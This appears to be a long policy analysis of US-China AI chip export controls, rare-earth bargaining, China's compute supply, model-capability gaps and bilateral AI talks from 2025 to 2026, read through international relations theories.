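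Companies were supposed to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, but that month, after protests from industry and American partners, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The chairman of the House Select Committee on China, who generally favours strict controls, supported the decision because the rule could have made it harder to export American AI technology to allies.

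An offensive realist could defend either the rule or its withdrawal. Worldwide licensing would have made smuggling to China harder, but it might have pushed other countries toward Chinese suppliers. Institutionalists can explain the rule's failure more easily, because Washington tried to impose limits on friendly countries instead of negotiating them.

### Rare earths and the truce of 2025

Trump announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April 2025. Two days later China responded by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets made from them, which are used in cars, missiles and many other machines. These controls soon affected the chip dispute as well.

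That same month the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, which in practice stopped the sales. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments. Meanwhile, some carmakers had to halt production because they could not get magnets. Washington added pressure at the end of May by restricting sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted the restriction in early July after negotiators met in London.

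On 14 July Nvidia said the government had promised licences for the H20. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that the sales were part of the agreement on magnets. He also said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called the controls a negotiating chip, although in June he had told senators that there was no exchange of chips for rare earths. In August Trump called the H20 obsolete and announced that the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue from its sales in China.

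The two countries went through a similar cycle that autumn. On 29 September BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its blacklist restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. On 9 October China added five more rare earths to its controls and claimed the right to require licences for some foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, China suspended its October controls and BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, as Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) describes.

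Institutionalism explains this truce well. The two sides made matching concessions, and International Trade Insights (2025) shows that BIS wrote the suspension in two phases, so that the Affiliates Rule would return after a year unless officials acted. A penalty that returns by default gives China a reason to keep its commitments. In November 2026 BIS renewed the suspension for only two months, until 10 January 2027, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) gives no reason for the short period.

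But the truce was shallow in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense. Each government mainly gave up a measure it had announced a few weeks earlier. The United States kept its main chip controls, and China kept its April 2025 licensing system.

### Why both countries hold choke points

*Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, argues that global economic networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs. A government with authority over a hub can cut a rival off from the network (the "chokepoint effect") or gather information from the traffic passing through the hub (the "panopticon effect"). The article's main examples are international payments and the internet, where Washington had both kinds of power.

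The United States and China each control important parts of the AI supply chain. American companies dominate the design of AI chips and make some of the tools that chip factories need. The US government claims authority over many foreign chips made with American technology, so it can restrict sales by a factory in Taiwan. China refines around 90% of the world's rare earths.

Farrell and Newman argued that a government can make little use of a hub without the laws and agencies to control it. China had held the minerals for decades but lacked a legal system for denying them to particular buyers abroad. It passed a general export control law in 2020, and its 0.1 per cent rule of October 2025 closely resembled the American claim over foreign products.

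Their theory explains how states can coerce each other, but not when they will choose to. An offensive realist can see a choke point as a weapon, a defensive realist can see it as a source of fear, and an institutionalist can see it as something to trade. Using a choke point also encourages the target to find other suppliers, such as Nvidia's Chinese rival Huawei or new mines and refineries outside China.

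### Bargaining, caution or defeat

The American retreat over the H20 could have been a bargain, a precaution against a dangerous escalation, or a defeat for the policy of denial. Each explanation implies a different prediction of what Washington would do next.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Bargaining** (institutionalism) | Each easing brings a Chinese concession, and Washington restores the control if China withdraws the concession | Washington eases controls and asks for nothing |
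| **Caution** (defensive realism) | Washington first eases the controls that most alarm Beijing, even when it is not short of minerals | Washington eases controls only under pressure or for money |
| **Defeat for denial** (offensive realism) | Washington eases controls while it lacks other supplies and tightens them once it has some | Washington keeps easing after its supplies are secure |

For example, suppose the United States could replace Chinese magnets in three years, while China would need six to replace American chips. If Washington retreated only because it had to, we would expect it to allow some chip sales for about three years and then stop them. If it was bargaining, the sales could continue for as long as China kept delivering something useful.

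Lutnick's remark about magnets is good evidence that the H20 was part of a deal, but it does not show whether the US was bargaining or had been defeated, because a government can make a bargain under pressure. There is less evidence of caution, since officials talked about magnets, revenue and market share, and none of those quoted above said that the ban had frightened Beijing. Bessent also changed his position, which is a reason not to put much weight on any single public explanation. Internal papers about mineral stocks, written before the decision, would be far more useful.

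### H200 licences and China's reluctance to buy

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and the formal rule followed on 15 January 2026. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales, but under the rule it considers each application separately (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20, measured by TPP.

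The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) required sellers to show that the exports would not take factory capacity away from American customers, buyers to have adequate security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips. Chips arriving for those tests would presumably incur a 25 per cent tariff, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), so the government could make money from sales of chips manufactured in Taiwan.

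BIS also limited H200 sales to Chinese customers to half the volume sold in the United States. The limit could reflect a concern about relative gains, although it compares sales of only one product, and American companies could also buy newer chips that Chinese customers could not.

Trump justified the decision by pointing to American jobs and revenue for taxpayers, and he named no Chinese concession in return. The rare-earth truce was already in place, so the H200 decision is harder to explain as a bargain than the H20 decision, unless it was partly meant to keep the truce. It is also hard to explain with offensive realism, because the leading state was letting its rival buy a much better chip than before, unless the sales weakened Huawei by taking its customers, as Trump's advisers had argued they would.

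China was slow to buy the chips. In July 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in the H20, which the company denied, and officials then discouraged companies from ordering it. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents that H200s were not permitted. Later that month, it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch.

Both defensive and offensive realists would expect this reluctance, since Washington could cut off the chips again and Lutnick had said publicly that dependence was the aim. But if China could trust the supply, defensive realists would expect it to buy more freely, while offensive realists would expect it to keep building its own industry almost regardless of the expense.

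### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent one in another country. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS decided in January 2009 that access to computing power over the internet did not count as an export, and confirmed this in 2014. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule to close most of that gap.

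Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies that are based in China or another country under an American arms embargo, or whose parent company is. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, so the rule also affects much smaller projects. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres count together if they are linked to work as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work between them.

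The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many American-owned customers there. It formally cancels most of the diffusion rule, which the government had stopped defending 18 months earlier.

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, when the government published it in the Federal Register, the official journal for American regulations. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) had reported on 16 November that it took effect immediately, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gave a delay of 90 days. The 90 days come from section 744.24(b)(3) of the rule, which gives data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

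BIS wrote in the rule that it wanted to make it harder for companies in "countries of concern" to train advanced models (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). In 2023 it had emphasised China's armed forces. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (House Select Committee on China, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Offensive realists expect a policy aimed at the lead itself. A defensive realist could reply that a model trained for business can also find flaws in a power grid's software, so limiting all advanced training may be the only way to limit the dangerous kind.

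The rule also requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their users, ABC News reported. American officials could therefore learn who is renting the chips as well as who cannot, which is a small example of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect.

China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November over a US rule on data-center chips, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Washington had released the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi. Its release counts against the idea that fear of losing rare earths now prevents Washington from tightening controls at all. The rule might still be a bargaining move, because American negotiators can trade away a new control. Institutionalism will have explained it best if Washington softens the rule in return for a Chinese concession,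 but offensive realism will look stronger if Washington keeps it through damaging retaliation.

### Nvidia, Bessent and Lutnick

All of these explanations treat the United States as a single actor with a strategy. The events of November 2026 suggest that the decisions also depended on Nvidia and on which officials were winning the policy debate in Washington.

Nvidia had an interest in selling to China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly argued that the controls had failed and were helping Chinese competitors. He met Trump at the White House a few days before the company announced in July 2025 that H20 sales to China would resume. But access to the president did not guarantee results, since Nvidia had failed to prevent the ban on the chip that April.

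The argument in 2026 was about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and rented computing power to Chinese customers. American officials suspected it of sending chips to China illegally. Megaspeed said there was no evidence of this and that it took export law seriously. According to *US Treasury Secy Confronts Commerce Secy* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), which relied on CNN's reporting, Bessent confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room on 5 November because the Commerce Department had not blacklisted the company.

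Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. The New York Times reported that US intelligence suspected Alice Huang of spying for China, which China denied. The next day Bessent said on television that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted to restrict Megaspeed for months, but that "Commerce has the pen". In *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, Catalini and Rugaber (2026) called this an unusually public rebuke and cited a New York Times report that Lutnick had resisted tighter limits on sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips to China.

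The rule on data centres came three days later. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described it as the first policy response to the scandal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. This probably reflects a serious dispute about who was in charge, because a department would otherwise be unlikely to announce that others had written its rule.

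Lutnick's Commerce Department defended itself in a joint statement with the Justice Department, saying that it had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and taken part in inspections in Singapore the following month. The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation. Catalini and Rugaber report in *Nvidia Scandal Sparks Trump Cabinet Split* that a person familiar with the Commerce Department's investigation denied that Nvidia had interfered.

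Trump offered a different explanation, suggesting that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. He added that he understood both sides. His suggestion is the clearest official statement of caution in the sequence. It fits defensive realism if Lutnick feared a spiral of hostility, or the idea that China had forced a retreat if he feared losing access to rare earths. However, Trump had a reason to credit a member of his cabinet with a respectable motive.

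The administration was unclear even about which chips China could have. Bessent said that Trump wanted China to get no Nvidia chips above the H100. But since January, BIS had been accepting licence applications for the H200, which has the same processing power as the H100 and better memory.

The scandal probably explains when the November rule was issued better than it explains what the rule contains. Officials could hardly have written 132 pages of regulations in the four days after Huang resigned, and Wiley Rein call the rule "long-awaited". The House of Representatives had already passed a bill to control remote access. Without the scandal, Washington might have issued a similar rule months later, or held it back while talks with Beijing went well.

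### Neoclassical realism

Neoclassical realists, whose approach Gideon Rose named in a 1998 review article, try to combine these domestic causes with the structural ones. They agree with other realists that a country's relative power sets the general direction of its foreign policy. They add that leaders have to recognise a threat and then get officials, legislators and companies to act on it, so a government may respond late, too weakly or inconsistently.

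Randall Schweller used this approach in *Unanswered Threats* (2006) to explain why some states respond too weakly to dangerous rivals. He argued that this often happens when their leaders disagree about how serious a threat is or what to do about it. If the Treasury wanted to blacklist a company and the Commerce Department hesitated, that would be a minor example.

This account fits the American record since 2022 better than a purely structural theory does. The controls have become broader under two very different presidents, which suggests a lasting cause such as China's growing power. Morrison Foerster describes a clear long-term trend that has advanced "in fits and starts". But the decisions on the diffusion rule, the H20 and the H200 are easier to understand when the influence of companies and rival departments is considered too.

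The same approach should apply to China. Chinese chipmakers benefit when Beijing keeps Nvidia out, while Chinese AI companies want the best chips they can get. The mixed signals about the H200 in January 2026 could reflect a dispute between officials who sympathised with different industries. Outsiders know much less about such disputes in Beijing than in Washington because Chinese ministers do not criticise each other in public, so Chinese policy can look more strategic than it is.

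Legro and Moravcsik's complaint that realists borrow too much from rival theories applies strongly here. An analyst could credit every tightening to the balance of power and every loosening to lobbying, and no American decision would count against realism. The explanation of the November rule also came after the event, when the quarrel was already well known.

A prediction made in advance would be more convincing. The public can comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027, and officials may still revise it. If company lobbying matters most, officials will probably weaken the rule substantially once the scandal fades, even if China offers nothing in return. If neoclassical realists are right, the restriction will probably survive in some form, and any delays or exceptions will probably follow disagreements within the administration.

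## Whether the controls have kept China behind

Offensive realists can defend export controls only if the controls hurt China more than they hurt the United States. Defensive realists expect the controls to backfire by pushing China to make its own chips. After four years, the controls look much more effective when we compare the two countries' chip counts than when we compare their AI models.

### How much compute China has

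Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) that would provide the same processing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, and that their share was falling. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates would add about three percentage points. Including them would bring the Chinese share to roughly 8 per cent, closer to the estimate in *Geopolitics of AI*.

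Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. But even Huawei's best chip has only about half the processing power of an Nvidia H100. Its expected output for 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia.

Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip quickly. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the 1.5 million chips use foreign memory that was stockpiled or smuggled, and that half use a slower substitute. Only about 240,000 contain fast memory made in China. The stockpile should run out in 2026, and Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it has only Chinese memory.

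Nobody has a good figure for Chinese demand for AI chips, but it clearly exceeds supply. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, assumed that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. CFR calculated that even then, Huawei's output would fall from 4 to 2 per cent of Nvidia's while Chinese demand kept growing. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, blames the shortage on the controls on chipmaking equipment. Both think tanks argue for strict controls, but Epoch AI's separate estimate for 2026 is about the same as CFR's.

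### Smuggled and rented chips

Smugglers had supplied about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025, according to the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a likely range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI based the estimate on two methods. Adding up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, then adjusting for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling, gave about 530,000. Multiplying the number of dealers in China's grey market by how much each one sells gave about 700,000. The range is wide mostly because investigators could be detecting anything from a tenth to four-fifths of the trade.

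Customs records also support this conclusion. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long denied that the company's chips were being smuggled. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

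Huang's admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, but it doesn't show how much. The case of Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the scandal, shows why the amount is hard to establish. Epoch AI cites press reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and that Nvidia could account for about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may be in China or elsewhere. Huang testified that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of its chips, and that Nvidia put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

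Renting American chips may matter more than smuggling them, and outsiders know even less about it. Bresnick (2026) writes in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that ByteDance and Alibaba train models on American chips in third countries. At Huang's hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, named Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as places where Chinese developers reportedly do this (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Much of this was legal before the rule of November 2026. Chris McGuire, who worked on the original controls in the Biden White House, said in the CFR podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* that DeepSeek could have legally trained its V4 model entirely on American cloud services.

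| Source of China's compute, around the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese production | About 1.2 million |
| Smuggling | 660,000 (likely range 290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Renting from cloud companies | Somewhere between 670,000 and 9 million |

The rental figures come from a blog post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* Chinese companies would have the use of about 2.5 million H100-equivalents under the lowest figure and about 11 million, or half the world's supply, under the highest. The higher total is hard to believe because it rests on an upper limit for how much they could be renting, but nobody knows how far below that limit the true amount is.

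### How far behind Chinese models are

The German broadcaster DW says China has gone from up to five years behind the United States to a few months behind. Epoch AI's index, which goes back to 2023, shows a smaller change, and more recent results depend heavily on who chose the tests.

| Period | Measure | Chinese gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI's index | 4 to 14 months, 7 on average |
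| April 2026 | CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index | About 5 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index | About 1.5 months |
| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis's revised index | 47 points against 65 |

The blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated the two July figures in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Artificial Analysis gave a lot of weight to short programming tasks and work as an agent, both of which Kimi K3 does very well. Epoch AI's index covers more subjects, including advanced mathematics, where Kimi K3 is weaker.

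Measured in percentages, the gap also narrowed and then widened. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). On the December index, the best Chinese model scored 28 per cent below the best American one.

Much of that jump comes from a change in the test. Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), explains that Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October, adding realistic software engineering, scientific tasks and more questions it keeps private. A Kimi model that had ranked fourth in the world on the old version dropped sharply on the new one. Qi, who runs an AI business, thinks the revision exposed a weakness older tests had missed. CAISI had similarly found in the spring that DeepSeek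 V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the tests its developer had chosen, and eight months behind on CAISI's own.

All these figures measure how long ago an American model first reached the level of today's best Chinese one. A government deciding whether to slow down would rather know how long China will need to reach the level of today's best American model. Scaling01 projected in July that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after that model's release, although the gap measured backward was then about five months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months.

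The controls have not produced a clear, lasting increase in the American lead. The gap was still around half a year in mid-2026, and it is too early to tell whether it has really widened since.

### Efficiency and copying

Chinese models have been closer to American ones than China's share of compute would suggest. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a sixth each year, and both countries learn these methods at the same time, China should be about 13 months behind. Its models have usually been about half that far behind.

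Chinese developers may have made up the difference partly through their own methods. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that the chip ban forced them to find more efficient designs and share them openly. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. But efficiency cannot explain everything, because Kimi K3 is almost twice the size of DeepSeek's model and scaling01 considers it less efficient at reasoning than its American competitors.

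Distillation, or training on American models' answers, probably explains some of the rest. Scaling01 found that Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since autumn 2025, despite having less compute, and that Anthropic had repeatedly traced distillation to Chinese laboratories. But Chinese developers may also have improved faster because following a leader is easier than leading, or because they trained their models to do well on popular tests. Scaling01 also looked only at the fastest-growing Chinese companies. No one has worked out how much each cause contributed.

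American companies are now trying to prevent distillation, so a growing gap in 2027 would suggest, but not prove, that Chinese developers had depended on it. Qi and CFR both point out that American companies increasingly use their own models to develop the next ones, which could also widen the gap.

### What China would have done anyway

China's drive to make its own chips predates the controls, though critics often blame them for it. Bresnick says the drive began more than a decade ago, and in CFR's *The U.S.-China Chip War, With Chris McGuire*, McGuire points to successive five-year plans and to Made in China 2025, an industrial programme launched in 2015. The question is whether China did more after October 2022 than it would have without the controls.

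China's main state fund for the chip industry gives a rough measure of spending. It raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in 2024. The second round was 47 per cent larger than the first, and the third 69 per cent larger than the second. Spending grew faster after the controls, but not by enough to look like a new policy.

Growth in China's chip output slowed from about 27 per cent a year between 2018 and 2021 to 8 per cent between 2021 and 2024. China's statistics bureau counted 174 billion chips of all kinds in 2018, 359 billion in 2021 and 451 billion in 2024. The pandemic boom in electronics inflated the earlier rate, and most of these chips are simple ones that have little to do with AI.

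The change in AI chips is much bigger. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts Huawei's revenue from them at $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 and $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) cites $7.5 billion for all of 2025. The business has grown very fast on either figure, though both can be right only if Huawei earned more than 60 per cent of its 2025 AI chip revenue in the last quarter.

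The controls probably helped Huawei most by removing its competitor. Chinese companies that would have preferred Nvidia had to look elsewhere, and Hugging Face describes how avoiding Nvidia became a practical choice rather than a patriotic one. Beijing then discouraged purchases of the H20 and, according to Bresnick, told data-centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. Chinese policy therefore caused some of Huawei's growth in 2025 and 2026, although Beijing might not have dared to impose it if Nvidia's best chips had still been freely available.

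Even the years before 2022 are an imperfect comparison, because the United States was already restricting Huawei. It blacklisted the company in May 2019 and cut it off from Taiwan's chip factories in 2020. The 2019 round of state funding may therefore have been a response to American pressure, and only the 2014 round clearly came before it.

### The arguments for and against the controls

McGuire argues that the controls were always meant to hurt more over time. A developer with relatively few chips could still build a good model in 2025, but each generation needs more compute than the last. Chinese companies complain of a shortage. China has plenty of electricity and a government willing to pay, and McGuire has no doubt that without the controls it would have built some of the world's largest data centres. Instead, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per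 cent of the capacity of the largest American one.

Bresnick adds that Beijing will pursue self-reliance whatever Washington does, so selling China better chips would only help it in the meantime. He sees the controls as a way to give the American military more time. China's armed forces have tried to buy American chips and have asked for DeepSeek's models in procurement documents. He accepts that some military uses, such as recognising targets in images, don't need advanced chips.

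Sebastian Mallaby, who supported the controls in 2022, now doubts them. In his podcast conversation with McGuire he argued, much like Ding, that a lead of three to six months matters less than putting AI to work quickly. He also thinks the government cannot enforce the rules, because of the smuggling and renting, and because only a handful of officials check shipments. If he is right, the United States has given up sales and provoked China's controls on rare earths for a lead of a few months.

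McGuire's argument is stronger on chips. China is short of them, and the shortage would be much smaller if it could buy Nvidia's best chips and the machines to make its own. Mallaby's argument is stronger on models, because four years of controls have not obviously increased the US lead. But the lead might have disappeared without the controls, so a steady lead is not evidence that they failed.

Offensive realism therefore gets some support, because the export controls have hurt China. Defensive realists were right that the controls would also encourage China to build substitutes, but they have not shown that the substitutes outweigh the loss. Controls on chipmaking equipment make that outcome less likely this decade, because they limit how far Huawei can increase production to meet the extra demand for its chips.

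### Trade expectations and Taiwan

Controls could also backfire by making war more attractive. Liberals had long argued that trading partners have too much to lose by fighting, and realists that a dependent country may fight to secure its supplies. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (1996), the political scientist Dale Copeland argued that a country has good reason to keep the peace if it expects trade to continue, but may prefer to fight before it grows weaker if it expects its partner to cut it off.

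Let *p* be the chance that trade continues, *B* the benefit if it does and *C* the cost of losing it. Peace is then worth

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

Suppose the benefit of trade (*B*) is 10 and the loss from being cut off (*C*) is 20. Peace is then worth 7 if trade is 90 per cent likely to continue, and −11 if it is 30 per cent likely. A government that values war at −8 would keep the peace in the first case and fight in the second, with the switch at 40 per cent. But if the country learned to make the goods itself and *C* fell to 5, peace would be worth at least −5 even if a cut-off were certain, so the government would always prefer it to war. By Copeland's logic, China's chip industry, which worries Washington, could make a war over chips less likely.

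The standard case is Japan in 1941. Japan bought about 80 per cent of its oil from the United States. In July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, Washington froze Japan's assets, which in practice stopped the oil. Britain and the Dutch did the same. Japan had perhaps two years of oil in reserve. Its leaders decided to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, and in December they attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering.

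China has low expectations of future access to chips. Bresnick writes that Beijing knows Washington could cut it off at any time and that a temporary pause in the controls does not change this. Taiwan, which Beijing claims, makes most of the world's advanced chips, so it might seem to be for China what the oil-rich East Indies were for Japan in 1941.

The comparison is weak in several ways, however. A navy without oil stops within months, while chips that China already owns will keep working for years. Japan could capture oilfields and run them, but Taiwan's factories depend on foreign machines, parts and engineers, and would probably be useless to an invader. The embargo of 1941 ended most of Japan's trade with the United States, whereas the chip controls cover a small part of China's. Japan was already fighting a major war in China when the embargo began. China can retaliate by restricting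 rare earth exports, and both China and the United States have nuclear weapons.

China might instead be tempted to destroy the factories, though this would also do great harm to its own economy. The controls bar China from the most advanced chips made there, while American AI companies depend on them, so a war that stopped production could narrow the American lead. But China also needs many ordinary chips from abroad. Epoch AI modelled several shocks, including a disruption in Taiwan, and found China 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to interruptions in chip supply.

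China did not attack Taiwan in the four years after October 2022. This is only mild evidence against the theory, because Copeland predicts a higher risk of war, not when a war would start. An attack would not confirm the theory either, since Beijing claimed the island long before anyone made advanced chips there. Chinese planning documents that linked the timing of military action to the supply of chips would be better evidence.

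Copeland's theory implies that Washington could reduce the danger without selling China better chips, by making its promises about the remaining trade more believable, though that will be difficult after its reversals over the H20.

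## What US-China talks on AI have produced

American and Chinese officials have talked about the dangers of AI since 2023, but they have mostly kept the talks separate from the dispute over chips. So far they have agreed on a dialogue, a channel for reporting incidents and a statement about nuclear weapons. American officials also describe an understanding about military AI, but Beijing does not appear to have confirmed it.

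### From Woodside to Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start formal talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line between the two capitals, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Technology officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Four people who attended said the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. Chinese participants might remember it differently, but the two delegations seem to have been badly matched.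 *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites the Geneva meeting in advising both countries to send senior officials together with technical experts.

That November in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States made no new commitment, since it had already declared in 2022 that it would keep a person involved in such decisions. China had apparently never promised this in public before, so it did take on a new commitment, at least on paper.

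In the statement, neither country promised to keep AI out of the systems that warn of an attack and advise leaders how to respond. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI's warning of incoming missiles would still make the decision, but might have little basis for doubting the warning. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing has published the view that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and that both sides should also consider the benefits.

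Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the Geneva talks modest. The channel did not outlast the Biden administration, and Asia Society blames this mainly on how Washington staffed it. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue.

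### The summits of May and September 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 17 May the White House had presented the summit as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compares the two governments' accounts and finds a "mutually useful ambiguity", in which both claimed stability but meant different things by it.

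On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). He presented this as a way to communicate rather than a treaty. The Americans had also reportedly planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

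Greer said that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the talks, although Beijing wanted to renegotiate them. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests for his visit to Washington that week. Leaving chips out made it easier to reach some agreement, but it also ruled out the kind of bargain that would most interest an institutionalist, in which China accepts a limit on its AI in return for better chips.

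On 24 September, before meeting Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence, his preferred term for AI, "exactly where it is", and that China agreed. Hours later Xi stood beside him and said both countries had a responsibility to manage AI and keep it under human control. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, since Xi did not ask for any particular rule, but Trump's summary of China's position left out the responsibility that Xi stressed.

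The two governments then published separate lists of what they had agreed, the White House in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The table compares the lists and adds what each side has published since.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
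|---|---|---|
| **Dialogue** | The two countries "established" an SI Dialogue on risks and benefits | They "agree on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits |
| **Next exchange** | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| **Incident channel** | Agreed, for SI incidents | Agreed, for AI incidents |
| **Testing models before release** | Bessent expected exchanges on this (10 November) | Absent from the September list and the Shenzhen account |
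| **Military decisions** | Bessent reported agreement that humans must be involved (20 November) | Xi said AI must always remain under human control, without mentioning military decisions (19 November) |

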